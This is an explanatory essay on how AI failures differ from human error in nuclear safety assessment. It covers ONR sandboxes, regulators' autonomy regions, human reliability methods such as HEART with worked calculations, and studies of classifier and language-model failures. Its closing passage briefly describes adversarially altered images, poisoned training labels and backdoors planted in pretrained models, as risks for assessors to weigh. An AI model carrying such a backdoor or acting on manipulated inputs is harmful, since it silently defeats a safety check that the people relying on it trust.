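# How AI failures differ from human error in safety risk assessment

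## What a safety assessment asks when an AI takes over part of a person's job

A safety assessment examines how an activity could harm people or the environment, how likely that harm is, and whether the precautions against it are good enough. Nuclear sites, railways, airlines and hospitals carry out these assessments before they change the way they work. The usual methods don't fit well when a computer system that learned its behaviour from examples takes over, or assists with, a task that trained people used to perform. The assessor has to compare people with a machine that fails in different ways, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

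Two invented examples illustrate the comparison. In the weld example, a site takes 10,000 X-ray images of welds a year, 100 of which show a real defect, and plans to have an AI read them. People miss 10% of the defects, or ten a year, while the AI misses 5%, or five. In the glovebox example, ten workers handle radioactive material through sealed gloves built into a closed box. An AI-controlled robot would replace all ten, which would take them away from the radiation and put a mechanical arm inside the box that contains the material.

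Both have real counterparts in Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear sites, runs "regulatory sandboxes", workshops where regulators and companies discuss a new technology before anyone asks permission to use it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers a proposal from Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, the firm behind the Hinkley Point C power station, to inspect welds with AI. One AI component would sort the X-rays into cleared and defective, and another would pick out the defects that need action. A qualified radiographer would look at every X-ray with such a defect, but only at a periodic sample of the cleared ones. The target is a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, the present industry standard, so the invented miss rate of 10% for people is plausible.

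In ONR and the Environment Agency's 2023 *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, participants considered two arrangements for using a robot in a glovebox. In one, a person steers the robot's arms from a distance while the AI pushes back against dangerous movements. In the other, the robot does the whole job while a person supervises remotely.

### Hazards, safeguards and the safety case

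A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the radioactive material in the glovebox. Risk combines the chance of that harm with how bad it would be. A failure occurs when a part, a program or a person does not do what the task requires, whether or not anyone is hurt. An inspector who overlooks a crack has already failed, even though the leak may come ten years later or never. A safeguard is a measure that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits that harm.

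Weld inspection is itself a safeguard, so the main danger from a bad weld reader is that people rely on protection that isn't there. The glovebox robot can also do damage directly. The 2023 participants thought a fully autonomous version would need a new kind of enclosure, strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert during a fault.

Engineers stack several safeguards, a practice called defence in depth, so that harm follows only if every one fails. Suppose the site in the weld example also pressure-tests its pipes, and the test misses one bad weld in ten. Inspectors let through ten of the 100 defective welds, and the test lets through one of those ten. This calculation holds only if the welds that inspectors miss are no harder than average for the test to catch. When one failure makes another more likely, which assessors call dependence, the extra safeguard helps less.

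The operator of a nuclear site sets all this out in a safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide for its inspectors, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. The operator writes and owns the case, and must point out its weak spots and uncertainties. ONR also expects the operator to disclose any use of AI in preparing it. The new guide replaced two older ones to turn safety cases back into working documents that help people run a plant, according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR is also revising the broader principles behind the guide. It consulted on a new edition in the summer of 2026 and expected to publish the final text in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

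For the sandboxes, ONR and its partners built mock safety cases around the same basic claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will keep meeting them. Engineers know how to support each claim for a pump, but all three are hard to support for an AI because of how engineers have learned to deal with failure.

### How engineers deal with failing parts, programs and people

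Some failures are random. Nobody can predict when a particular bearing will wear out or a particular relay will stick, but across thousands of similar parts, failures occur at a fairly steady rate. Engineers measure that rate, fit spares and replace parts before they wear out.

Other failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design. If a programmer types the wrong limit into a pressure controller, the controller will do the wrong thing whenever the pressure reaches that range, and so will a spare controller running the same program. Counting breakdowns is little help with such mistakes. Software engineers try to prevent and find them by writing a complete specification, tracing each requirement into the code, reviewing the work and testing it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR by the consultancy Adelard, explains the two parts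 of British nuclear practice. The operator shows that the developers followed good practice throughout ("production excellence"), and independent assessors examine the finished system ("independent confidence building measures").

A safety assessment cannot treat a radiographer like hardware, which wears out at a predictable rate, or like software, which a reviewer can read line by line. Instead, regulators require organisations to train, certify and monitor their staff, and analysts assign each task a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at it on one attempt under stated conditions. This approach works largely because people resemble one another. The mistakes operators made under time pressure twenty years ago are a fair guide to the mistakes operators will make next year, and an examiner who watches a candidate handle five faults learns a good deal about how the candidate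 would handle another.

### Software whose rules nobody wrote

An AI component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by engineers. To make the weld reader, developers would collect X-ray films that experts had already labelled. A training program would adjust a model's internal numbers until its answers matched the labels as closely as possible. The developers would then freeze the model and test it on films not used in training. Both proposals in ONR's 2026 sandbox were for frozen models. Some systems keep learning in service, but an operator would have to show that every change the learning could cause is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases.

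A frozen model is software, so its failures are, in principle, systematic. The usual treatment for software should suit it, except that engineers can't write a complete specification. If they could state the right answer for every possible film, they could program those answers directly and would not need AI. They can only write down a general aim, such as finding the defects, so the training films have to serve as the detailed specification, and any gaps in the films become gaps in the specification.

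In the later steps, reviewers cannot trace a requirement to the part of the model that carries it out. Developers cannot fix a wrong answer by correcting a faulty line of code, so they retrain the model, which can make previously correct answers wrong. Testing is of limited help because a model's output can change abruptly between two similar images, so correct answers on both are weak evidence about the images in between.

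Adelard considers it more practical to treat an AI model's failures as if they were random, since nobody can list the inputs that will cause them. But engineers who use a failure rate for a relay also know how the relay breaks and how that affects the rest of the plant, and Adelard finds that they lack the knowledge to model current AI's failures in that way. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) went further and held that no method existed for assigning a failure probability to an AI component.

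An AI should not be licensed as a person would be, even if it does a person's work. A radiographer who moves from one type of weld to another brings a general knowledge of metal, cracks and X-rays, and usually knows when to ask a colleague. A model's good score on one type of weld does not show that it has this knowledge or will recognize when it needs help. The participants in the 2023 sandbox advised operators to assume, whenever they move an AI to a new operation, that its existing training data are no longer adequate. Adelard also warns that people around the system easily credit it with the understanding that a human in the same job would have.

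None of this rules AI out. A model that does one narrow task is much easier to check than a general-purpose one. For example, a radiographer can look at the same film as the model and see whether the defect is there. ONR's 2026 sandbox found no fundamental reason the weld proposal could not fit within existing regulation, though this finding rests on limited information and is not a formal ONR position. Much of the safety would have to come from the rest of the system, such as conventional equipment that blocks any dangerous command the AI issues.

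### The regulators' four regions

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) states that AI systems may fail "in ways both similar to and different from conventional systems and humans". The regulators give several reasons. It is not yet clear how a system's output follows from its input, so the causes of a failure are hard to establish. Many of the checks that engineers apply to ordinary software may not reveal all the errors in an AI system. A system that adapts in service can also change until its earlier tests no longer apply, although this is not a concern for a frozen weld reader. The regulators based their statement on reasoning rather than incident records, at a time when the industry had little experience of AI in safety work. The paper is not binding, but the NRC still presented it as a set of guiding principles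 on its website in November 2026.

The same paper sorts uses of AI into four regions of a chart with two axes. One axis is autonomy, which runs from AI that advises a person to AI that acts under human supervision, or with little or no human involvement. The regulators distinguish autonomy from plain automation, such as a protection system that shuts down a reactor when a reading passes a fixed limit. An autonomous system responds to situations that its makers did not program in advance. The other axis is the significance of failure, or how much a wrong output could affect safety or security.

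| Region | Autonomy | Effect of a failure | Example of a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | AI advises, a person decides | Minimal or none | Suggesting which turbine maintenance jobs to drop |
| Two | AI acts, with supervision at most | Minimal or none | Dropping those jobs from the schedule itself |
| Three | AI advises, a person decides | Could be significant | Helping to design or maintain safety systems |
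| Four | AI acts, with supervision at most | Could be significant | Running control and protection algorithms |

The regulators give turbine maintenance as a single example for both low-consequence regions; the table's split between advising and acting is an interpretation of it. They use the example to warn that a tool that seems unrelated to reactor safety can still affect it. If the tool cuts maintenance too much, the turbine trips more often, the reactor shuts down more often, and the protection systems have to work more often than their designers intended. In region one, the operator can still catch the mistake before acting on it. In region two, the operator may have less time to step in and has to maintain the model so that its performance does not decline unnoticed.

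In region three, people have time to check the AI's output before they use it. Safety depends on how good that check is, because an error they miss could do serious harm. In region four, there may not be enough time for this check, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to contain the consequences when it fails.

The chart ranks uses but doesn't measure their risk, and a use can move between regions without any change to the software. An AI that reads weld films belongs in region three if a radiographer re-reads every film. If the radiographer re-reads only a sample of the films the AI cleared, as in the 2026 proposal, most of the AI's "no defect" results take effect unchecked, and the use moves much closer to region four.

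The chart leaves out whether anyone would notice the failure. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR as a companion to its other study, adds this as a separate factor. It grades a system with a minor effect on safety functions as low risk if people or monitors can readily detect its failures, and as medium risk if they cannot. For a significant effect, the grades are medium and high. This matters for welds because a defect that the AI misses leaves a film marked "cleared", like thousands of correctly cleared films, whereas a robot arm that swings into a wall is an obvious failure.

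### The order of the work

To compare an AI with the people it would replace or assist, an assessor needs answers in roughly this order:

1. How often do people fail at the task now? Their performance, or that of the best alternative, is the baseline. In the weld example it is ten missed defects a year.
2. In what ways does the AI fail, including ways in which no trained person would?
3. How often does it fail, and under what operating conditions does that estimate hold? The AI's five missed defects a year are worth only as much as the tests behind them.
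4. Which failures could happen together, either in several copies of the same AI or in the AI and the person who is supposed to check it?
5. How does the risk that the change removes compare with the risk that it adds, counting everyone affected? For the glovebox, that means setting the radiation dose of ten workers against the chance that the arm breaks the box.
6. Is the residual risk, the part that remains after all the safeguards, tolerable? In Britain the operator must also show that it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

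## How often people fail at the task

To set a human baseline, an assessor needs to know how many errors people made and how many chances they had to make one. In the weld example, inspectors miss ten of the 100 defective welds a year, so their human error probability is 10%. Dividing the ten misses by all 10,000 films would give 0.1%, which is misleadingly low because nobody can miss a defect on a film of a sound weld. On the other 9,900 films, inspectors can make a different error, the false alarm, by reporting a defect that isn't there, and this error needs its own baseline.

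Missed defects are hard to count because they stay hidden until a pressure test, a leak or a second look at the film exposes them, so the site's records will show too few. The site could mix films with known defects into the ordinary workload and count how many the inspectors find. If they missed 10 out of 100, the true miss rate would probably lie between 5% and 18% (the 95% confidence interval). For many tasks, analysts can't collect even that much evidence, since an operator may face a particular reactor emergency once in a career or never. They then estimate the probability of failure from what they know about similar tasks, using a family of methods called human reliability analysis (HRA).

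### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The analyst first has to work out what could go wrong. Most analysts sort errors using a scheme that goes back to the psychologist James Reason.

A slip is a sound plan badly carried out, as when an inspector sees a crack and means to click "reject" but clicks "clear". A lapse is a failure of memory. For example, the phone rings halfway through a batch, and the inspector skips two films on returning. In a mistake, the person carries out a faulty plan as intended, such as clearing a weld after taking a crack for a scratch on the film. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without intent to harm. An inspector who is behind schedule might give each film one minute instead of the required three. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats rule-breaking under a separate heading in its guidance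 on human factors.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better screen layout prevents slips but doesn't help an inspector who can't tell a crack from a scratch, and further training won't help someone whose schedule allows one minute a film. It also matters for the estimate, because the usual methods cover some kinds of error better than others. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a study for HSE, report that critics fault the older methods for neglecting the organisation around the worker and "errors of commission", in which a person does something wrong instead of leaving something out. The usual methods account for violations mostly through the conditions that encourage them, such as a reward for speed, so an assessor who takes a baseline from these methods should ask separately how often people break the rules.

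### Four ways to estimate an error probability

In most methods, the analyst takes a standard value for the kind of task and adjusts it for the circumstances, according to *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024). The methods differ in how finely the analyst divides the task and in where the numbers come from.

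The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and a colleague set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC, divides tasks most finely. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and looks up a basic error probability for each one. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for factors such as stress and poor equipment, and for dependence between steps. Finally, the analyst draws a tree whose branches show each step going right or wrong, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

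If a task has three independent steps and people get each one wrong once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. For probabilities this small, the handbook lets analysts add the three figures, which gives 3%. This shortcut becomes less accurate as errors become more common. At one error in ten attempts per step, it gives 30% instead of the correct 27.1%. THERP analysts also account for the chance that people catch their own errors. The method is slow to apply, and Bell and Holroyd say training takes one to two weeks.

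J. C. Williams devised the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the 1980s at the Central Electricity Generating Board of England and Wales. Users match the whole task to one of nine general descriptions, each with a basic error probability. These range from 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed to 0.00002 for responding to a command with the help of an accurate automated supervisor. Users then choose which of 38 "error-producing conditions" apply, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity can multiply the error probability by up to 17, shortage of time by up to 11, and low morale by up to 1.2.

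SPAR-H, a quicker method that American regulators use for nuclear plants, has just two basic values: 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening) and 0.001 for action (doing what the diagnosis or the procedure calls for). The analyst adjusts these for eight factors, among them the available time, stress, training and the quality of the equipment. Multiplying several bad conditions together can produce a "probability" above one, so the current version includes a correction:

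adjusted probability = (basic value × combined multiplier) ÷ (basic value × (combined multiplier − 1) + 1)

With a basic error probability of 0.01 and a combined multiplier of 200, plain multiplication gives 2, which is impossible for a probability, while the corrected formula gives 0.67. HEART has no such formula, so its users cap the result at 1.

The newest of the four is the NRC's Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA). *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) explains the general IDHEAS procedure behind it. The analyst describes the situation, identifies the critical tasks, and examines both the time available and the ways people's thinking could fail. Twenty factors, from noise and heat to staffing and mental fatigue, can change the result. The NRC supports the method with tables of human error data from published research, including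 data on several factors acting at once. How to combine such factors is still unsettled, and the NRC has interviewed the developers of HRA methods about it.

### The weld inspectors, calculated with HEART

To estimate the inspectors' miss rate with HEART, the analyst starts with the task description "routine, highly-practiced, rapid task involving relatively low level of skill", which has a basic error probability of 0.02 and a range of 0.007 to 0.045. These figures and the multipliers below come from tables that NASA reproduced in a 2006 review of HRA methods.

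Two conditions make the work harder. Some defects barely show against the grain of the film, which HEART users call a low signal-to-noise ratio, with a maximum multiplier of 10. Some of the readers are also inexperienced, for which the maximum is 3. Neither condition applies in full, so the analyst judges what proportion of each is present, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

factor = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

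A proportion of zero gives a factor of one, which leaves the estimate unchanged, and a proportion of one gives the full multiplier. If the analyst gives the weak signal a proportion of 0.2, the factor is 9 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8. A proportion of 0.4 for inexperience gives 2 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8. The estimate is then 0.02 × 2.8 × 1.8 = 0.10, or ten missed defects in every 100.

The neat match with the ten misses a year proves little, because an analyst who knew the answer beforehand could easily have chosen proportions that produce it. Other defensible choices give very different baselines:

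| What the analyst changes | Calculation | Missed defects per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 × 2.8 × 1.8 | 10 |
| Judges both conditions milder (0.1 and 0.2) | 0.02 × 1.9 × 1.4 | 5 |
| Judges both conditions worse (0.4 and 0.6) | 0.02 × 4.6 × 2.2 | 20 |
| Uses a maximum of 8 for inexperience | 0.02 × 2.8 × 3.8 | 21 |
| Assumes that inspectors read the films at 3 a.m. | 0.02 × 2.8 × 1.8 × 2.4 | 24 |
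| Calls the work a complex task that needs a high level of skill | 0.16 × 2.8 × 1.8 | 81 |

The last row shows the weakest point in the calculation. Radiographers would object to the phrase "relatively low level of skill", and HEART's description of a complex, skilled task seems to fit their work better. But that category has a basic error probability of 0.16, which the same adjustments raise to a miss rate of four defects in five, and no site would tolerate that. The analyst may have counted the difficulty of the films twice, once in classing the task as complex and again in the adjustments. Bell and Holroyd list this kind of double counting among HEART's drawbacks, along with the chance that two assessors reach very different figures for the same task.

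The multiplier of 8 for inexperience comes from the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a version of HEART rebuilt for nuclear work with its own error data. NARA's multiplier for a weak signal is the same as HEART's. The 3 a.m. figure comes from *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016). Bell and Williams reviewed some 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data. They propose a new multiplier of 2.4 for the difference between the best time of day, around 4 p.m., and the worst, around 3 a.m. They kept 32 of HEART's 38 original conditions unchanged, including the two in the weld calculation. This is weaker support for those conditions than it may seem, because they found no new evidence either way for some of them and Williams was reviewing his own method.

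Even when an analyst is sure of every choice, the basic value still has a range, from 0.007 to 0.045. Multiplying both ends by the same factors gives roughly 4 to 23 missed defects per 100, which includes the AI's five.

### How close the estimates come

According to Williams's own figures for HEART, which NASA quotes, 70% of assessments were within a factor of ten of the measured error rate and more than 85% were within a factor of 100. The estimates tended to be slightly pessimistic, and two hours' training raised the share within a factor of ten to about 80%. For the weld example, a factor of ten either way would cover any miss rate from 1% to 100%.

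In an independent 1997 test, which Bell and Holroyd summarise, 30 practitioners each estimated the error probabilities of 30 tasks. Only the organisers knew the true values. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a fast screening method from the nuclear industry. In all three groups the estimates correlated with the true values, and no method outperformed the others. The organisers also found room for practitioners to apply all three methods more consistently.

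For NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, 14 licensed nuclear crews later worked through simulated accidents in a research control room run by the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Bye's (2018) slides, *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, list 13 human reliability analyses (HRAs), all made without seeing the crews' results. According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, analysts underestimated the crews' failures in one accident scenario and overestimated them in another. The calculated and observed results spread over a factor of nearly 1,000. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to differences in the analysts' knowledge and experience, and to having little clear guidance on how to apply the methods. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, repeated the exercise with operating crews on the simulator of an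 American plant.

A simulator study of 14 crews is too small to measure rare failures. If people fail at a task once in 1,000 attempts, there is only a 1.4% chance that any of the 14 crews will fail at it. For such tasks, a simulator can show an analyst how crews go wrong, but it can't confirm the failure rate.

Bell and Williams nonetheless conclude from the validation studies that HEART's results broadly correlate with known data. Both verdicts can be right, because an analyst can rank tasks correctly from most to least error-prone while getting the absolute figures badly wrong. A ranking is often all a plant needs, since managers can use it to decide which task to redesign first. Comparing a person with an AI depends far more on the absolute figures. In the weld example, the AI's advantage is a factor of two, which is much too small for any of these methods to detect. An assessor who has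 only a HEART estimate for the inspectors cannot justify claiming that the AI is better. The assessor could test that claim by hiding several hundred known defects in the inspectors' normal workload and having the AI read the same films.

Glovebox workers rarely tear a glove or drop a container, so there is less to measure. The site would have to combine its own incident records with an HRA estimate and carry the wide range of possible human error rates through to the comparison. If the robot looks better only at the high end of that range, the result depends on the human error rate, which is then worth estimating more carefully.

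### Rescues that nobody counts

All these methods produce a probability of failure. People also prevent accidents, but analysts count this only where they anticipated the need for it. NASA's review works through an example in which a crew can step in after equipment fails. The analysts assign made-up probabilities of 0.001 to the crew misreading the situation and 0.003 to a botched response, so the crew fails about four times in 1,000 and rescues the mission the rest of the time. These rescues are counted because the analysts included a branch for them. An analysis may have no branch for a rescue like Chesley Sullenberger's in 2009, when he lost both engines over New York and landed on the Hudson River.

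*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that human failure causes between 50% and 90% of accidents, depending on the industry. Investigations begin after something has gone wrong, so they record few of the cases in which a person noticed the problem in time. Where people do most of the work, including most of the work of preventing accidents, a high human share of accidents is to be expected and is not evidence that machines in their place would have fewer.

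In the weld example, the AI finds five more defects a year than the inspectors do. But an inspector who reads films all day may also notice that the bad welds all come from one machine, or that two films carry the same serial number, and call the site. Nobody counts these calls as part of film reading, and an AI that sorts films into "cleared" and "defective" does not make them. If the calls help the site find more than five defective welds a year that the films alone would not have revealed, replacing the inspectors lets more bad welds through. The 2026 sandbox proposal, which keeps a radiographer on some of the films, might preserve some of these calls. If a robot replaced all ten glovebox workers, nobody would be there to feel that a container is heavier than it should be.

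An assessor can't simply add a bonus for human ingenuity, because people also improvise badly. Xiao and colleagues recount how operators at Chernobyl in 1986 broke safety protocols and misjudged the reactor's stability. A fair count would include every time someone went beyond the procedure, whether it helped or hurt. Sites could collect some of this data by asking staff to log such occasions for a few months, reading near-miss reports, and running simulator sessions with a fault that no procedure covers. The log will be incomplete, because people tend to forget a problem they fixed in ten seconds, but even a rough count is better than the default of zero that most comparisons use.

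*State of science evolving perspectives on human error* argues that the field should shift its focus from individual error to the failure of whole systems. On that view, the inspector's error rate depends partly on the films, the shift pattern and the schedule. HEART's multipliers are consistent with this, since most describe the job and its surroundings and only a few describe the worker. But a regulator deciding whether to approve a particular AI still needs the error rate under current conditions. The paper's argument matters most for how the assessor uses that rate, because it suggests that the site could lower it without buying an AI.

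### Whose performance to compare with

So far the baseline has been the site's present inspectors, who vary in experience and are sometimes tired. This is the right comparison for forecasting how many defective welds will go into service next year with and without the AI, because those inspectors are the people who would do the work. But the worse a site trains its inspectors, the easier it is for an AI to outperform them, so a manager who wants the AI approved has little reason to improve the training.

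An attentive, competent inspector is a stricter standard. In the HEART calculation, removing the inexperience leaves 0.02 × 2.8, or 5.6 missed defects per 100, and the AI's lead shrinks from five defects a year to less than one. People affected by the work can reasonably expect the site to provide such inspectors, and some legal standards refer to such a person. The 90% detection target in ONR's 2026 sandbox is similar in that the industry standard applies whatever a particular site achieves. But no workforce is attentive and fully experienced all year, so a regulator who rejects an AI for falling just short of this standard may leave the work to real inspectors who miss twice as many defects.

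The remaining candidate is the best arrangement the site could have without AI, such as a simpler machine or the same people working in better conditions. If the site produced clearer films and changed nothing else, the HEART estimate would fall to 0.02 × 1.8, or 3.6 misses per 100, which is fewer than the AI's five. The AI would probably also do better on clearer films, so the assessor would have to test it on them before deciding which is better. The site could also add a second reader, though the gain depends on how often both readers miss the same defect.

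The choice of comparison matters even more for the glovebox. Compared with ten workers with their arms in the gloves, a robot gets credit for all the radiation dose they no longer receive. But a mechanical arm that a person steers from another room, without AI, would also spare them much of that dose, and engineers know far more about how such an arm fails. Compared with that arm, the AI gets credit only for what it does better, such as working faster or steadying a clumsy movement, and its particular ways of failing count fully against it. This comparison is the fairest test of whether AI is needed, but it is also the easiest for opponents to abuse, since they can always imagine a better machine that nobody sells. An alternative should count only if the site could install it at a known cost and by a known date.

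A site can reasonably work out all three comparisons, because the AI's side changes little between them. It should base its forecast of harm on the people who do the job now, and its decision to adopt on the best alternative it could really have. The competent inspector is mainly useful for checking the site's own staff. If they fall far below that standard, the site has a training problem to fix whether or not it buys the AI.

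## How AI failures differ from human errors

The AI in the weld example misses five defects a year and the inspectors miss ten, but these totals don't show which defects each misses. If the AI's five are all among the inspectors' ten, switching to the AI causes no new misses. If they miss entirely different defects, the AI finds all ten that the inspectors would have missed, but clears five welds that they would have rejected, one of which could have a long crack that any trainee would see.

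AI models fail on cases that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 large language models 544 simple questions. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to get every variant right on every repeated try. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions all right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Tests that report only a single-try score don't show this drop.

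Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual perception than on text. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the results overstate how often models fail in everyday use. But the results show that a model can solve a problem and then get a near copy of it wrong, which an examiner who licenses people can usually rule out.

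### Nine features compared

The table compares a trained person with a fixed image classifier, such as the weld reader. This kind of AI component sorts images into categories and doesn't change in service.

| Feature | Trained person | Fixed image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A slip, lapse, mistake or violation, often encouraged by the working conditions | A gap or a false pattern in the training data |
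| Where errors fall | Mostly on faint, ambiguous or unfamiliar cases | On cases that were rare in training, including some that people find easy |
| Warning signs | Hesitation, slow reading, a question to a colleague | Usually none |
| Awareness of being wrong | Partial | None, only a score that may not track accuracy |
| Effect of fatigue | More errors late in a shift and at night | None |
| Repeatability | May answer differently on a second reading | Same answer to the same image file |
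| Change over time | Gains experience, forgets, picks up habits | Stays the same while films and equipment change |
| Deliberate manipulation | Bribery, pressure or deception, one person at a time | Altered images or training data, with the same effect on every copy |
| Explanation afterwards | Gives reasons, which may be incomplete or wrong | Gives no reasons, but engineers can rerun the film |

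### Where the training films run out

An inspector's error often depends on when they do the inspection. Someone who passes a cracked weld at the end of a night shift might well reject the same radiograph the next morning. Training has already fixed how a classifier will respond to that radiograph, so its error doesn't depend on when it processes the image.

The training films take the place of a specification that nobody can write, and they cover some defects much better than others. Suppose 2,000 of them show defects, of which 1,500 are gas bubbles and only ten are fine cracks. Training adjusts the model whenever it gets a film wrong, so it can be corrected many times on gas bubbles but rarely on fine cracks. A model that misses only the ten fine cracks still finds 99.5% of the defects, and training does little to improve it. In safety work the rare cases often matter most. Adelard notes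 that plant faults and other abnormal conditions make up a very small fraction of real operating data, although operators often rely most on the AI during them. Developers can add extra examples of rare defects, but the model may then raise more false alarms.

Training films can also contain a misleading pattern. Adelard gives the example of a model meant to find abnormalities in medical X-rays. If most of the abnormal images came from one hospital, the model could learn to detect the hospital's name on the image instead. A model that reads weld films could do the same with a contractor's stamp. It would score well on test films from the same contractors but miss a defect when a contractor with a good record made a bad weld.

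Similar films can also be classified differently, for a related reason. A classifier in effect draws a boundary between "cleared" and "defective" through the space of all possible images. Training fixes this boundary near the training films, but elsewhere its position is largely accidental. Two exposures of the same weld can therefore fall on opposite sides because one is slightly darker. Adelard warns that faults in classifiers also turn up far from the edge cases that testers of ordinary software concentrate on.

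Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared how people and models cope as pictures get worse. They used existing results in which people sorted pictures of objects into 16 categories under 65 conditions, each a type of distortion (such as blur, noise or low contrast) at a given strength. To put all the distortions on one scale, they measured difficulty by how far people's accuracy fell below its level on clean pictures, divided by the normal spread of that level. People's accuracy fell gradually and in much the same way whatever the distortion. Models varied more, with accuracy that held up well under some distortions and collapsed under others. A site that has tested its weld reader on faded films therefore can't assume it will cope equally well with grainy ones, though it might reasonably assume this of an inspector.

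### Warning signs and doubt

People often give some sign that they are struggling. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 adults without forensic training to tell real photographs from AI-made imitations. The pictures were the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Each person judged 20 pictures and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Four AI models that accept both pictures and text judged all 200 real photographs and 1,200 fakes.

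People's accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7. The fastest fifth of their answers took a median of 12 seconds and were 72% correct, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were 61% correct. A supervisor could use slow answers to decide which films need a second look. A fixed classifier generally does the same amount of computation for every film, so its speed doesn't indicate which of its answers are less reliable.

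The models were less accurate when they reported higher confidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% of the time at level 7. People chose "unsure" for 5.4% of their answers, while three of the models never chose it and GPT-5.1 chose it for nine of 1,400 pictures. The test set probably exaggerates the problem, since six in seven pictures were fake and the models leaned heavily towards answering "real". Newer models have also replaced these four. Still, the models' answers were more informative than their confidence ratings suggested. When Tan and colleagues combined each answer with its rating to rank the pictures by how fake they looked, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people.

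The weld reader would give a score with each answer, such as 0.99 for "cleared". The score reflects how strongly the film matches patterns from training, so 0.99 does not mean that one such film in 100 has a defect. A film unlike any training film can match strongly for the wrong reason. Adelard advises assessors to treat such scores as approximations at best and to keep them out of reliability calculations. Engineers can check the scores by collecting several thousand films that scored about 0.99 and counting those with defects, but the result applies only to similar films.

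The same problem is more troublesome in language models. They are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a false statement can be as likely a continuation as a true one. They can therefore produce fluent, plausible answers that are wrong, known as hallucinations. Adelard considers it generally impossible to eliminate hallucinations from language models, so designers have to build ways to catch them into the rest of the system.

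### Where the AI does better

The weld reader doesn't get tired, so nothing like the 3 a.m. multiplier in the inspectors' HEART estimate applies to it. In *Extraction of clinical findings from mammography and breast ultrasound reports* (2026), a person extracting 40 findings from 29 breast-imaging reports overlooked three, the kind of lapse the weld reader avoids. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked one. The test is far too small to establish either rate.

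A fixed classifier runs the same calculation on the same file every time, so an engineer can reproduce any error it makes, and identical films get the same answer no matter who is on duty. The drawback is that a second reading by the same model finds nothing new, and every copy of the model makes the same mistake.

A language model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, because it calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness, as Tan and colleagues did, which makes the answers nearly repeatable but no more accurate.

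Models can also be much better at avoiding false alarms. In the photograph study, people rejected 35.8% of the real pictures as fake, while the four models rejected none in 800 judgements. Receipts were hardest for people, who rejected about half of the real ones, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. Gemini 3 Flash got 90% of the receipts right overall, against 61% for people. But the four models avoided false alarms on photographs by requiring so much evidence to call a picture fake that they missed most of the fakes. Engineers can adjust the balance between false alarms and misses in a classifier. The weld site could lower the score at which the model flags a film, which would mean fewer misses but more false alarms. A manager who tells inspectors to be more suspicious has much less control over the result.

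### Change, manipulation and explanation

Inspectors change without anyone planning it, as they gain experience, forget things, pick up shortcuts and leave. A frozen model stays the same, but a new X-ray source or welding method can make its old test results less valid, which is known as drift. Correcting people is also safer, because an inspector who takes a course on fine cracks is unlikely to forget what a gas bubble looks like, while a model retrained on fine cracks might lose its ability to recognize gas bubbles.

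A contractor might bribe or threaten a human weld inspector but can't do that to an AI model. However, someone with access to the image files could alter one so slightly that a person would see no difference, yet the model would clear the weld. Someone who supplied training films could label defective welds as sound. Developers often start from a model that another company has trained, and Adelard notes that such a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave wrongly under particular conditions. A trick that works on one copy of a model works on every copy, while a contractor would have to corrupt each inspector separately.

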